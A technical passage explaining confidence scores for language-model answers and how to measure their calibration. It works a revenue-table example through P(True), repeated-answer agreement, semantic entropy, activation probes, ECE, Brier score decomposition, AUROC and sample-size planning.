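P(True) requires a second call to the model. The analyst gives the model the question and the proposed answer, asks whether the answer is true or false, and takes the probability of the token "True" as the score. If the model is shown Ferrow's $48.2 million and gives "True" a probability of 0.72 and "False" 0.18, with the rest spread over other tokens, P(True) is 0.72. Some researchers divide this by the combined probability of "True" and "False", which gives 0.72 / 0.90 = 0.80. In the English test by Srey and colleagues, this division raised the AUROC from 0.62 to 0.74.

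The method is usually traced to *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* by Kadavath and colleagues (2022). It needs token probabilities and one extra call per answer, or 1,000 extra calls for the revenue table. Without token probabilities, the analyst can ask the model to write the probability as a number. Meyer and colleagues also call this P(True), although it is stated confidence from a second call. The second-call score ranked answers about as well as the score written with the answer, with an AUROC of 0.920 for DeepSeek and 0.959 for Sonnet. But DeepSeek's second-call scores were too low, averaging 0.776 when 91% of its answers were correct.

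P(True) is the probability that the model writes "True" after a question and an answer. The second call adds no information about Ferrow. If the training data lacked the company's revenue, P(True) can reflect only how plausible $48.2 million is for a company of this kind, and the figure scores as plausible because the same model produced it.

Models also tend to give higher scores to answers that appear as their own. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) gave six open models the same question and answer twice, once with the answer in the model's earlier reply and once with it in the user's message. On a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, presenting the answer as the model's own raised P(True) by 16 percentage points on average, a stated percentage by 18 points, and a rating in words, from "very low" to "very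 high", by 27 points.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues therefore suggest copying the model's answer into a new user message before asking for a score. This reduced ECE by an average of 0.10 for P(True) and 0.18 for stated percentages. The improvement may be smaller on the revenue table, because the test had the model score all four options of each question, three of which were always wrong. Lowering every score will usually improve calibration when three-quarters of the answers are wrong. The result doesn't show that the new scores rank answers better.

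### Agreement across repeated answers

To get an agreement score, the analyst asks the same question several times in separate conversations and counts how often the answers match. This method works with any model that returns text, as long as its answers can vary between runs. Ten runs of the revenue table cost ten times as much as one.

Suppose ten runs give these revenues for Ferrow:

| Revenue | Number of runs |
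|---|---|
| $48.2 million | 4 |
| $61 million | 3 |
| $35 million | 2 |
| $52 million | 1 |

The agreement score for $48.2 million is 4/10, or 0.4. To count correctly, a program must treat "$48.2 million" and "$48,200,000" as the same answer. The 1% rule does this for revenues, but for answers in words, researchers need a way to judge whether two answers mean the same thing.

Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023), groups answers by meaning and measures how widely they are spread over the groups. A simple version multiplies each group's share of the answers by the logarithm of that share, adds up the results and reverses the sign. For Ferrow this gives

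−(0.4 ln 0.4 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 1.28.

The entropy would be 0 if all ten answers agreed and 2.30 if all ten differed, so a low value means high certainty. Some versions of the method use token probabilities and weight each group by the probability of its answers instead of counting runs. Semantic entropy describes the whole set of answers, so it is the same whether the table shows $48.2 million or $52 million, even though those two answers have agreement scores of 0.4 and 0.1.

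Longer texts need another step, because two company profiles rarely match word for word. *MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) splits a response into separate statements and uses another language model to check each one against 20 further responses. A response that supports the statement counts as 1, one that contradicts it as 0, and one that does neither as 0.5. The statement's score is the average. If 14 responses support it, four do neither and two contradict it, the score is (14 + 4 × 0.5) / 20 = 0.8.

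These scores all measure how consistently a model gives an answer. An invented value scores high if the model repeats it each time, which can happen when one figure is much more typical than the rest or when the temperature is low. Meyer and colleagues compared each answer with three more answers and found that all three agreed with the original in four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Sonnet's eight. Agreement had an AUROC of 0.765 for DeepSeek and 0.790 for Sonnet, well below the AUROC of stated confidence. Averaging the two scores did not reliably improve the results.

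Three extra answers allow only four scores (0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1), so this was a weak version of the method. More runs would give finer scores, but they can't reveal an error the model repeats every time.

When a paper reports near-perfect results, it helps to check what the researchers counted. Cacioli reports an AUROC of 0.999 for "self-consistency" over ten answers, but that score is the number of answers that match the correct one. To compute it, the analyst would already need to know Ferrow's revenue.

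### Confident errors about facts a model can recall

A model that has learned a fact can still answer incorrectly, with a high token probability and high agreement. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak et al., 2025) and later *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman et al., 2025) measured how often this happens in open models from Meta, Google and Mistral.

To study such errors, *HACK* first tested what each model could recall. Each model answered every question six times, once by always taking the most likely token and five times by random sampling. *HACK* counted a fact as known if all six answers exactly matched the reference answer, and as unknown if none did. By this test, the models knew about two-thirds of the answers in TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and about a third in Natural Questions, a harder set. For fewer than 6% of the questions, some answers matched and others didn't.

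To check this division, they shifted the models' internal activity in a direction associated with correct answers. This should help only if the model has learned the fact. It corrected 13% to 21% of errors about known facts, compared with 5% to 7% of errors about unknown ones.

They then put the questions about known facts into new prompts. One prompt in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* came from a child who wanted help with a school project. Another described a student taking a hard test and contained deliberate spelling mistakes. *HACK* added instructions to be accurate and ordinary requests for help. The models then got between 4% and 14% of the known facts wrong. For example, Llama 3.1 8B had named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but switched to the Arctic fox when told to be truthful and meticulously accurate.

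*Trust Me, I'm Wrong* and *HACK* measured certainty by the probability of the first token, by the gap between the two most likely first tokens, and by semantic entropy. For each measure, the threshold for certainty was the one that best separated correct from wrong answers in a sample with equal numbers of each. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, between 10% and 40% of the errors about known facts counted as certain. In *HACK*, the share ranged from 9% to 43%, depending on the model, the prompt and the measure. With Mistral 7B on Natural Questions, it was 40% by first-token probability and 20% by semantic entropy.

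These are shares of the errors. If a model got 10% of its known facts wrong and 30% of those errors counted as certain, it would give certain but wrong answers on 3% of the known facts. Correct answers were still more certain than wrong ones on average, so both kinds of score could help tell them apart.

Asking a question differently only partly guards against confident errors, because the same ones tended to return. For Mistral on Natural Questions, the confident errors from two different prompts overlapped by 41%, compared with 14% for equally large random sets of errors. Post-training raised the model's confidence in its errors. About a fifth of the base model's errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.5, while about a fifth of the chat version's errors had one of at least 0.9.

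The model could get Quillmark's revenue wrong in this way even though it had learned the figure. The percentages do not apply to Ferrow. *HACK* uses the term "uninformed guess" for a confident error about a fact the model lacks, but it measures certainty only for facts the model knows.

### A probe on internal activations

To build a probe, the analyst collects questions with known answers, runs the model on them, saves its activations (the numbers it computes internally while it processes text) and marks each answer right or wrong. A simple statistical method then finds the combination of activations that best predicts the marks. After that, each new score takes very little computation. But the analyst needs a set of checked answers that resembles the table, and a model whose activations are accessible. Most commercial services don't provide that access.

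Cacioli trained probes for Gemma 3 4B on 2,000 trivia questions. On new questions, their AUROC ranged from 0.62 to 0.84, depending on where in the model the activations came from, compared with 0.554 for stated confidence. In *HACK*, probes were also more reliable than methods based on token probability or repeated answers at catching errors that were certain by every other measure.

In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) used probes to investigate why stated confidence is so often wrong. They studied small models from Meta, Alibaba and Mistral, mostly in their base versions. One probe predicted how often a model would answer a question correctly over 50 attempts. Another predicted the score the model would state if asked, without solving the problem, whether it could solve it. Both probes worked fairly well, so the models' activations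 contained information about both accuracy and the stated score.

Each of these probes defines a direction in the model's activations. Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions align, and is 1 when they are the same and 0 when they are perpendicular. In the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, the similarity between the probes' directions was below 0.04 at every layer. The stated score therefore depended on something almost unrelated to the pattern that predicted accuracy.

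Miao and Ungar had the model rate its confidence and solve the problem in the same reply. They took the difference in average activations between high and low confidence, and compared it with the difference between high and low accuracy. The two differences pointed in partly opposite directions, with a cosine similarity as low as −0.63. This result may not apply to the revenue example, where the model writes the figure first, because their prompt asked for the rating before the solution.

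They then shifted the activations by a different amount for each question until the stated score matched the estimate of the accuracy probe. They report that this cut calibration error by a factor of 4 to 7. Their results on mathematics problems vary more widely by model:

| Model | ECE of stated score | ECE after steering | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.149 | 0.037 | 4.0 times |
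| Mistral-7B | 0.351 | 0.033 | 10.6 times |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.360 | 0.107 | 3.4 times |

The improvement comes from the probe, which supplies the score the model is made to state. An analyst who can read the activations could put the probe's estimate directly in the table, without averaging 50 steered replies per question as Miao and Ungar did. It is an open question whether models with more than 8 billion parameters show the same separation.

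A probe can still give an invented value a high score. It learns whatever accompanied correct answers in its training questions, which might be a familiar name or an easy type of question. If the model gave correct revenues for most of the familiar companies in the training set, the probe could learn to respond to familiarity. It could then give an invented revenue for Ferrow a high score, because Ferrow's name is familiar to the model from supplier directories. A probe trained on trivia might not work on company accounts at all.

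### Why comparisons of stated confidence and token probability disagree

In *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023), Tian and colleagues found that stated confidence was better calibrated than token-based scores in models trained with human feedback. In *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (2024), Xiong and colleagues found that models overstated their confidence and that agreement between sampled answers was a better score. Kim and Kang also cite a 2024 study in which token probability did better on less common questions. Small private companies like Ferrow are a less common subject, so that result may be the most relevant to the analyst.

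The disagreement comes partly from the type of model. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured token probabilities on multiple-choice questions in the base and chat versions of six models, and found the same loss of calibration after post-training that OpenAI had reported for GPT-4. The ECE was between 0.04 and 0.10 in the base versions and between 0.11 and 0.42 in the chat versions. Stated confidence can therefore do better than token probability in a chat model partly because the token probabilities have become less well calibrated. But very small chat models often state near-maximum confidence for everything, and then token probability usually does better.

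Which score is better calibrated also depends on the task. Karmakar and Chatterjee compared the two scores in five chat models with up to 8 billion parameters. On MMLU-Pro, a difficult test with ten options per question, the models answered 16% to 29% of questions correctly, and their stated scores were 60 to 78 percentage points too high on average. Token probability was better calibrated in all five models. On easier tests, neither score was consistently better. If a model states high confidence whatever the question, its scores will look well calibrated on an easy test and badly calibrated on a hard one.

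The result can reverse on worked mathematics problems. In Miao and Ungar's experiments, token probability had an ECE of about 0.7 on these problems, far worse than stated confidence.

Some of the disagreement comes from how researchers measure the scores. Kim and Kang compared stated confidence with token probability in 20 combinations of model and question set. In eight of them, the better score changed when they measured token probability after a different prompt. On average, stated confidence ranked answers better when they measured token probability after the bare question, but token probability ranked them better when they measured it after the prompt that had produced the answers. Karmakar and Chatterjee found a similar problem with multiple-choice questions, where dividing an option's probability by the total for all valid options changed the ECE by 0.15 on average. A revenue column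 has no list of valid options, so results that depend on this step do not apply to it.

None of these 2026 comparisons covers the strongest commercial models, and the results for smaller models conflict too much to predict which score will work better. An analyst with access to both can compute them on the same checked rows and keep the one that better ranks correct rows above incorrect ones.

### Which score to use

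For a commercial model that returns only text, stated confidence is the natural starting point, and agreement is worth its cost mainly for rows where an error would be expensive. If token probabilities are available, saving them costs almost nothing. The call counts in the table below are for 1,000 companies, one per call, and exclude any work to check answers by hand. The table is a guide for figures that come from the model's memory, but extracted values need their own comparison, such as the invoice one below.

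| Score | Access and cost | What it measures | How an invented value scores high | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | Text only; 1,000 calls | Which number the model is likely to write after the answer | The figure looks plausible, or the model gives nearly everything a high score | A cheap first ranking with a capable model |
| Token probability | Token probabilities; 1,000 calls | How likely the model was to write these tokens | One typical or borrowed figure dominates the alternatives | Short answers, with probabilities saved as the model writes |
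| P(True) | Token probabilities; 2,000 calls | How likely the model is to call the answer true | The model lacks the same fact in both calls and favours its own answer | A second score for short answers, with the answer placed in a user message |
| Agreement or semantic entropy | Text only for the simple versions; 10,000 calls for ten runs | How consistently the model gives the same answer | The model invents the same figure each time | Finding figures that change between runs |
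| Probe | Activations and a set of checked answers; 1,000 calls, plus runs for training | Internal patterns that went with correct answers in the training set | The name or question resembles cases the model got right | Large, repeated jobs with an open model |

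## Measuring calibration on a checked sample

Model developers rarely publish calibration results. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* reviews the public reports on nine recent models and model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each report gives results on dozens of benchmarks, but none gives a calibration figure. Even a published figure would describe other questions than the analyst's, so the analyst has to measure calibration on the revenue table itself. This takes five steps:

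1. Draw a random sample of rows.
2. Fix the rule for a correct figure.
3. Look up each revenue in a source that the model did not supply.
4. Group the rows by score.
5. Compare the score with the accuracy in each group.

### Drawing the rows

In a random sample, every row has the same chance of being chosen. To draw one, the analyst can put a random number beside each row of the spreadsheet, sort by that number and take the first 200 rows. A sample chosen for convenience usually makes the model look more accurate than it is, because the model is most often right about the companies whose accounts are easiest to find. In the earlier table, where half the companies were listed and half were private, an analyst who checked only the listed ones would measure an accuracy of 90% instead of 63%.

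The analyst will find no accounts for some companies in the sample, but should keep these rows in the count and not replace them with easier ones. Suppose the analyst draws 220 rows and finds accounts for 200 of them, and the model's figures are correct for 126 of those 200. The accuracy over all 220 rows is then between 57%, if the other 20 figures are all wrong, and 66%, if they are all right. The lower end is more likely, because the revenue of a company that publishes no accounts is less likely to be in the training data. A test with fictitious companies can cover this case separately.

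Rows with an attached annual report need their own sample, because a model makes different kinds of errors when it copies a figure than when it recalls one. For all 200 rows in the example below, the model was given only the company's name. The analyst should save the table before checking it, because a second run could produce different figures and scores.

### Marking each figure

Even with the rule that a figure must be within 1% of the most recent published accounts, the analyst has to decide which day "most recent" refers to, which exchange rate to use for converting other currencies into dollars, and whether revenue includes subsidiaries. It is best to decide these before checking any row. Otherwise a figure that is 1.4% out and has a score of 0.95 may look close enough to pass.

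In *Beyond the Reported Cutoff*, Shah, Ye and colleagues (2025) made similar choices when marking answers to more than 197,000 questions about the revenues of US-listed companies. They named the financial year in every question, converted the answers to millions of dollars and compared them with Compustat, a commercial database of company accounts. They accepted errors below 10%, and their results held when they varied this limit.

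With a 10% tolerance, Ferrow's invented $48.2 million would count as correct even if the company's true revenue were $52 million.

The true revenue should come from the company's accounts or a company register. Any link or quotation the model provides is part of its answer and also needs checking, and asking the model again shows only whether its answers are consistent. The person looking up the revenue should start from the company's name and write the figure down before looking at the model's answer, because seeing the answer first could lead them to a document that happens to match it.

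Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, apply the same principle to an automatic grader, which searches for evidence using only the question. To test the grader, they had two people mark each of 400 answers independently, and a third settled the 44 disagreements. Checking revenues takes less judgement than checking answers in words. A second person can still recheck a few dozen rows for mistakes, though some errors in the reference data will remain.

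Errors in marking answers can reverse a comparison between two sets of confidence scores. Feng and colleagues had two models answer trivia questions and state their confidence, then compared the raw scores with corrected ones on 141 answers. A program that accepted only the exact reference wording rejected 48 of the 115 correct answers. The corrected scores had a Brier score (the average squared difference between score and outcome) 0.239 lower, and so better, than the raw scores when the program marked the answers, but 0.103 higher when humans did. When the researchers repeated the test on new questions with human marking, the raw scores again did better, but by only 0.017, which could be due to chance.

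Suppose, for example, that an analyst is comparing a raw score of 0.95 with a corrected score of 0.70, and a program marks Quillmark's correct revenue as wrong because the accounts list it in thousands, as 412,600. If the program had marked the row correctly, the squared errors would be 0.0025 and 0.09, which favours the raw score by 0.0875. With the wrong mark, they are 0.9025 and 0.49, which favours the corrected score by 0.4125. The marking error shifts the comparison by 0.5, twice the difference between the two scores. If a program's only errors are marking correct answers as wrong, every error favours the lower score.

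### Counting empty fields

Empty fields belong in a separate count because they contain no claim to check. The grading instructions in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) label an empty answer or "I don't know" as "not attempted", but count even a random guess as an attempt.

The model filled every row of the analyst's table. If the sample had included another 50 rows that the model left empty, the counts would have been 126 correct, 74 wrong and 50 empty. Accuracy among the answers would still be 63%, but 50% of the sampled rows would have correct figures and 30% would have wrong ones. The analyst should then report all three counts and compute calibration from the 200 answers.

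Published error rates use different denominators. Shah and colleagues define the hallucination rate as the share of failures in which the model gave a wrong figure rather than none. Here that would be 74 of 124 failures, or 60%, although only 37% of all answers are wrong.

### The reliability table

The 200 checked rows have three different scores:

| Score | Rows | Correct | Accuracy | Score minus accuracy |
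|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 120 | 84 | 70% | 0.25 |
| 0.85 | 50 | 30 | 60% | 0.25 |
| 0.60 | 30 | 12 | 40% | 0.20 |
| All rows | 200 | 126 | 63% | 0.2425 |

The average score is

(120 × 0.95 + 50 × 0.85 + 30 × 0.60) / 200 = 174.5 / 200 = 0.8725,

so the scores are about 24 percentage points too high on average. ffrench-Constant calls this difference the calibration gap. It is positive for overconfident scores and negative for underconfident ones.

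A reliability diagram plots the same table, with the score on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis. Perfectly calibrated scores lie on the diagonal. All three points here lie below it, which indicates overconfidence at every score. Accuracy still rises with the score, so the scores carry some information about which figures are correct.

### Expected calibration error

In the formula for expected calibration error (ECE), the vertical bars remove the sign of each gap:

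ECE = sum over groups of (rows in group / all rows) × |average score − accuracy|

For the sample, this is

0.60 × 0.25 + 0.25 × 0.25 + 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.150 + 0.0625 + 0.030 = 0.2425.

The ECE here equals the calibration gap because every group is overconfident. If some groups were underconfident, positive and negative differences between score and accuracy would partly cancel in the calibration gap but not in the ECE. An average score that matches overall accuracy is therefore weaker evidence of calibration than a low ECE.

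### The Brier score and its parts

The Brier score needs no groups, because it averages the squared errors of the individual rows. Lower is better.

| Score | Squared error if correct | Squared error if wrong | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 84 × 0.0025 + 36 × 0.9025 = 32.700 |
| 0.85 | 0.0225 | 0.7225 | 30 × 0.0225 + 20 × 0.7225 = 15.125 |
| 0.60 | 0.1600 | 0.3600 | 12 × 0.1600 + 18 × 0.3600 = 8.400 |

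The totals add up to 56.225, and dividing by 200 gives a Brier score of 0.281. For comparison, writing 0.63 in every row would give

0.63 × 0.37² + 0.37 × 0.63² = 0.63 × 0.37 = 0.233.

The model's scores do worse than this constant, even though the constant cannot tell one row from another.

To see why, take the 120 rows with a score of 0.95. Their average squared error is 32.7 / 120 = 0.2725. If the score had been 0.70, the group's actual accuracy, the average would have been 0.70 × 0.30 = 0.21. The difference of 0.0625 is the square of the 0.25 gap between score and accuracy. In general, a group with score s and accuracy a has an average squared error of

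a(1 − a) + (s − a)².

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that its expected value is lowest when the stated confidence equals the real probability of a correct answer. A forecaster therefore gains nothing by exaggerating.

Averaging over the groups splits the Brier score into three parts:

Brier score = calibration − resolution + uncertainty

The calibration part is the average squared gap between score and accuracy. In the sample it is

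0.60 × 0.25² + 0.25 × 0.25² + 0.15 × 0.20² = 0.059.

Lower is better here, and zero means perfect calibration.

Resolution measures how far the accuracy of each group lies from the overall 63%:

0.60 × (0.70 − 0.63)² + 0.25 × (0.60 − 0.63)² + 0.15 × (0.40 − 0.63)² = 0.011.

Resolution lowers the Brier score because groups with different accuracies help separate correct rows from wrong ones. More than two-thirds of it comes from the 30 rows scored 0.60, the only group whose accuracy is far from the average.

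Uncertainty is 0.63 × 0.37 = 0.233, the Brier score of the constant. It depends only on how many figures are correct, so changing the scores doesn't affect it. Together the parts give 0.059 − 0.011 + 0.233 = 0.281.

If the analyst replaced each score with its group's accuracy, the calibration part would fall to zero and the Brier score to 0.222, only 0.011 better than the constant. This would remove the overconfidence, but the new scores would still give little information about which rows are wrong, because the three groups have similar accuracies.

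### Area under the ROC curve

To compute the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the analyst pairs every correct row with every wrong one and calculates how often the correct row has the higher score. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) gives the usual rule for ties, which is to count each one as half.

The sample has 126 correct and 74 wrong rows, which makes 9,324 pairs. A correct row scored 0.95 ranks above the 38 wrong rows with lower scores, and a correct row scored 0.85 ranks above the 18 wrong rows scored 0.60:

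84 × 38 + 30 × 18 = 3,732 pairs in the right order.

The ties are pairs with the same score:

84 × 36 + 30 × 20 + 12 × 18 = 3,840 tied pairs.

The AUROC is (3,732 + 3,840 / 2) / 9,324 = 0.606, not far above the 0.5 expected by chance. About 41% of the pairs are ties, because the model uses only three scores.

The name comes from a chart of the shares of correct and wrong figures that the analyst accepts as the threshold for accepting a row is lowered. At 0.95, the analyst accepts 67% of the correct figures and 49% of the wrong ones. At 0.85, these shares rise to 90% and 76%, and at 0.60 the analyst accepts everything. Plotting the share of correct figures against the share of wrong ones and joining the points with straight lines gives the ROC curve. The area under it is again 0.606.

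How the analyst treats empty fields can change this result a great deal. Counting the 50 empty rows from the earlier variation as wrong answers with a score of zero would raise the AUROC to 0.765 and lower the ECE to 0.194, even though the scores on the 200 figures would be no more useful than before.

### One score for recalled and invented values

The 120 rows with a score of 0.95 have an accuracy of 70%, but this average could hide two very different kinds of row. Suppose we could trace the origin of each figure and found the following:

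| Origin | Rows | Correct | Accuracy | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recalled | 80 | 78 | 97.5% | 0.95 |
| Invented | 40 | 6 | 15% | 0.95 |
| Both | 120 | 84 | 70% | 0.95 |

The score of 0.95 is almost right for the recalled values and 80 percentage points too high for the invented ones. Only 2 of the 36 errors are recalled values, which could come from superseded accounts. The other 34 are invented, like Ferrow's $48.2 million.

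Suppose the analyst replaces 0.95 with 0.70 in all 120 rows. The new score is perfectly calibrated for the group, since 84 of the 120 figures are correct. But Quillmark's recalled revenue and Ferrow's invented one still have the same score. That score is now 27.5 points too low for the recalled values and still 55 points too high for the invented ones. An analyst who checked only calibration would wrongly conclude that the problem was solved.

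An analyst who has time to check 40 more rows from a group like this has to choose them at random, because all 120 have the same score, and will find 12 errors on average. If the invented values had a separate score, the analyst could check those first and would find 34.

Statisticians call the resulting error grouping loss. It is the part of the Brier score that arises when rows with different chances of being correct share a score. For these 120 rows it is

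(80 × 0.275² + 40 × 0.55²) / 120 = 0.151,

or 0.091 when averaged over all 200 rows. The full Brier score of 0.281 then consists of 0.059 from poor calibration, 0.091 from grouping and 0.131 that would remain even if recalled and invented values had separate, accurate scores. In this example, mixing the two kinds costs more than the overconfidence does. Giving each kind its own accuracy as a score, and correcting the other two groups, would raise the AUROC from 0.606 to 0.876.

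Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2024) found the same pattern in real answers. In *Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective*, they asked the open model Mistral-7B for the birth dates of 5,000 people and scored each answer by its consistency with other answers to the same question. Across all 5,000 people, the scores were close to the observed accuracy, but they were less accurate for less well-known people. Calibration was satisfactory for Americans and French people but very poor for almost all Indian and Chinese people.

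The revenue example uses a deliberately stark split. Chen and colleagues' estimates of grouping loss are mostly much smaller than 0.091. Some of their Brier scores exceed 1, so they appear to use Brier's original formula, which gives twice the values used here. Their largest estimate is about 0.05 after halving to match our scale. But these estimates are lower bounds, because the method detects only differences between the subgroups it can find. *Beyond calibration* (2022) tested image and text classifiers and found that substantial differences between groups remained after recalibration. For one image classifier, grouping loss was larger than calibration loss.

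Checking alone cannot produce the table above, because the analyst cannot see which figures are invented. But some visible features are related to whether a figure is invented, such as whether the company is listed, how large it is and where it is based. The analyst can record these features for each checked row, group the rows by them, and compare the groups' accuracy at the same confidence score.

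*Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (2024) proposes requiring calibration within many such groups at once, including overlapping ones. Testing visible groups can still miss a mix of recalled and invented values within one of them, such as private companies of similar size.

### Low numbers that mislead

Scores that barely distinguish between rows can still have a low ECE, as the example of a constant score showed. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) warns that this can happen when accuracy is high, and *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports AUROC alongside ECE for the same reason.

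*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* describes training the open model Qwen3-8B with a reward for accurate confidence scores. The ECE fell during training, but the AUROC did not improve. The model had mostly shifted between a few common scores until its confidence matched its average accuracy.

The Brier score reflects both calibration and discrimination, but a low value does not guarantee that either is good, because it also depends on how many answers are correct. Suppose 90% of the figures for large listed companies are correct and the model gives each one a confidence of 0.70. The Brier score is 0.9 × 0.3² + 0.1 × 0.7² = 0.13, although the confidence is 20 points too low. In the mixed table, a perfectly calibrated confidence of 0.63 in every row has a Brier score of 0.233. The large-company figures get a lower Brier score despite their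 worse calibration because the questions are easier.

Hoessly (2025), in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, shows the same effect with simulated medical predictions. In one simulation, the predictions equalled the true probabilities, which were spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the median Brier score was 0.167. In another, which used a different set of risks, every prediction was 0.1 too high, but the median was only 0.064. It therefore makes sense to compare the Brier scores of two sets of scores on the same rows, but comparisons across different tables can mislead.

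The AUROC measures how well the scores rank correct answers above wrong ones, which the ECE does not, but it misses miscalibration. Subtracting 0.3 from every score would leave the AUROC unchanged. An analyst who reports the reliability table, the Brier score with its parts and the AUROC will notice each of these faults, except when groups of answers with different accuracy share the same score.

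### Bunched scores and the choice of groups

The example uses only three scores, which is fairly realistic. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six models for confidence scores from 0 to 100 on multiple-choice questions and mathematics problems. Each model's three most common scores accounted for 78% to 92% of its answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 68% of its answers a score of 100, and 79% of those answers were correct. GPT-5.2 most often gave a score of 95, and 85% of those answers were correct.

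When scores take only a few values, the analyst can make one group for each, as in the reliability table. Otherwise, the analyst has to group neighbouring scores, and the choice of groups affects the ECE. The most common method divides the range from 0 to 1 into ten equal intervals. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), the paper on OpenAI's SimpleQA benchmark, uses 15.

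Wide groups can hide miscalibration because underconfidence in some rows cancels overconfidence in others. Suppose 27 of the 30 rows scored 0.60 had been correct instead of 12. That group would be underconfident by 30 points, and the ECE over three groups would be 0.2575. Putting all 200 rows in one group would reduce the ECE to 0.8725 − 0.705 = 0.1675.

Narrow groups can inflate ECE. With few rows per group, accuracy differs from the score by chance, and these differences add up because ECE ignores their direction. If a perfectly calibrated score had 20 groups of ten rows, each with a true accuracy of about 70%, the measured ECE would be about 0.11 on average, although the true value is zero. With the group sizes in the revenue sample, perfectly calibrated scores would produce an ECE of roughly 0.04, far below the measured 0.2425.

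Dai and Wang measured how much the choice of groups affects expected calibration error (ECE) when scores are bunched together. For the same GPT-5.2 answers and scores on a multiple-choice knowledge test, the ECE was 0.082 with ten intervals, 0.102 with 20, and 0.051 with ten groups containing equal numbers of answers. ECEs are therefore hard to compare without a description of how the scores were grouped.

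Some researchers avoid relying on one fixed way of grouping scores. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) uses the largest number of groups at which accuracy still rises steadily with the score. A smoothed version of ECE removes the boundaries between groups. *Calibration without Ground Truth* (2026) reports results for several grouping methods, so readers can see whether a conclusion depends on one of them.

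Changing the requested scale can also reduce the bunching. When Dai and Wang asked for a score from 0 to 20 instead of 0 to 100, the average ECE fell for all six models (from 0.08 to 0.05 for GPT-5.2, for example), and the scores better separated correct answers from wrong ones. It is unknown whether this carries over to company revenues. Dai and Wang also advise looking at the distribution of scores before computing anything, and this applies to any table. It takes a minute and shows whether a column of apparently precise numbers contains only three or four different values.

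### How many rows to check

The accuracy of 70% in the top group comes from 120 rows, and another random sample would give a somewhat different figure. The usual 95% margin for an accuracy a measured on n rows is

1.96 × √(a(1 − a) / n).

For 84 correct out of 120, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.70 × 0.30 / 120) = 0.082. The accuracy of all rows with a score of 0.95 therefore plausibly lies between about 62% and 78%. The whole range is well below 95%, so chance cannot explain the overconfidence.

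The accuracy estimates for the smaller groups are less precise. The range is 46% to 74% for the 50 rows scored 0.85, and 22% to 58% for the 30 rows scored 0.60. The top two groups differ in accuracy by 10 points, with a margin of error of 16 points, so the sample doesn't establish that rows scored 0.95 are more likely to be correct than rows scored 0.85.

This formula works poorly near 0% and 100%. For the 78 correct figures among 80 recalled values, it gives an upper limit above 100%. The Wilson interval, which most statistical software can compute, gives 91% to 99% for the recalled values and 7% to 29% for the invented ones, of which 6 out of 40 were correct. These ranges are so far apart that chance is very unlikely to explain the difference. But an analyst who tries 20 different ways of splitting the sample should expect about one to look significant by chance, so it is safer to choose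 a few splits in advance or confirm a surprising one on new rows.

*Calibration without Ground Truth* computes the Brier score's standard error by dividing the standard deviation of the squared errors by the square root of the number of rows. In the sample this gives 0.026, or a 95% margin of about 0.05. To compare the model's 0.281 with the constant's 0.233, the analyst should subtract one squared error from the other in each row and compute the margin of these differences, because both sets of scores apply to the same rows. The average difference is 0.048 with a margin of 0.035, so the constant is probably better. Using the 0.05 margin instead could make the two scores seem indistinguishable.

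The bootstrap gives a range for any of these measures. The analyst draws 200 rows at random from the checked sample, allowing the same row to appear more than once, and recalculates the measure. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the range. For the AUROC of 0.606, the range is roughly 0.53 to 0.68. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) uses this method for its confidence intervals. If a table has several years of revenue for each company, the analyst should draw whole companies instead of single rows, because errors about the same company tend to occur together.

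To plan a larger sample, the analyst can solve the margin formula for n. A margin of 5 points at an accuracy of 70% needs

n = 1.96² × 0.70 × 0.30 / 0.05² = 323 rows.

These must all have a score of 0.95. Such rows make up 60% of the table, so a simple random sample has to be larger:

| Margin for the 0.95 group | Rows scored 0.95 | Rows in the whole sample |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 81 | about 135 |
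| 5 points | 323 | about 540 |
| 3 points | 897 | about 1,500 |

Halving the margin of error requires checking four times as many rows. An analyst who only wants to know about one finite table can check fewer. If the table has 600 rows with a score of 0.95, checking about 210 of them gives a margin of 5 points for all 600, because the checked rows add no uncertainty.

Rare scores would need an even larger random sample, so it is more efficient to draw a fixed number of rows with each score, such as 100. The analyst then has to weight each score's rows by that score's share of the full table when calculating overall accuracy, ECE or the Brier score. Otherwise rare scores would count too heavily.

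A margin of 5 points is useful for replacing 0.95 with an observed accuracy, but the analyst needs far fewer rows to find out whether 0.95 is badly wrong. If only 14 of the first 20 rows with this score are correct, the Wilson interval runs from about 48% to 85%, which excludes 95%.

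## Testing the score where there is nothing to know

The analyst can add rows that have no correct answer, such as the revenue of a company that doesn't exist. The model must have invented any figure it returns for these rows, whereas checking a figure in a real row doesn't reveal whether the model invented it. The added rows therefore show what scores the model gives when it has nothing to recall.

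### Building the questions

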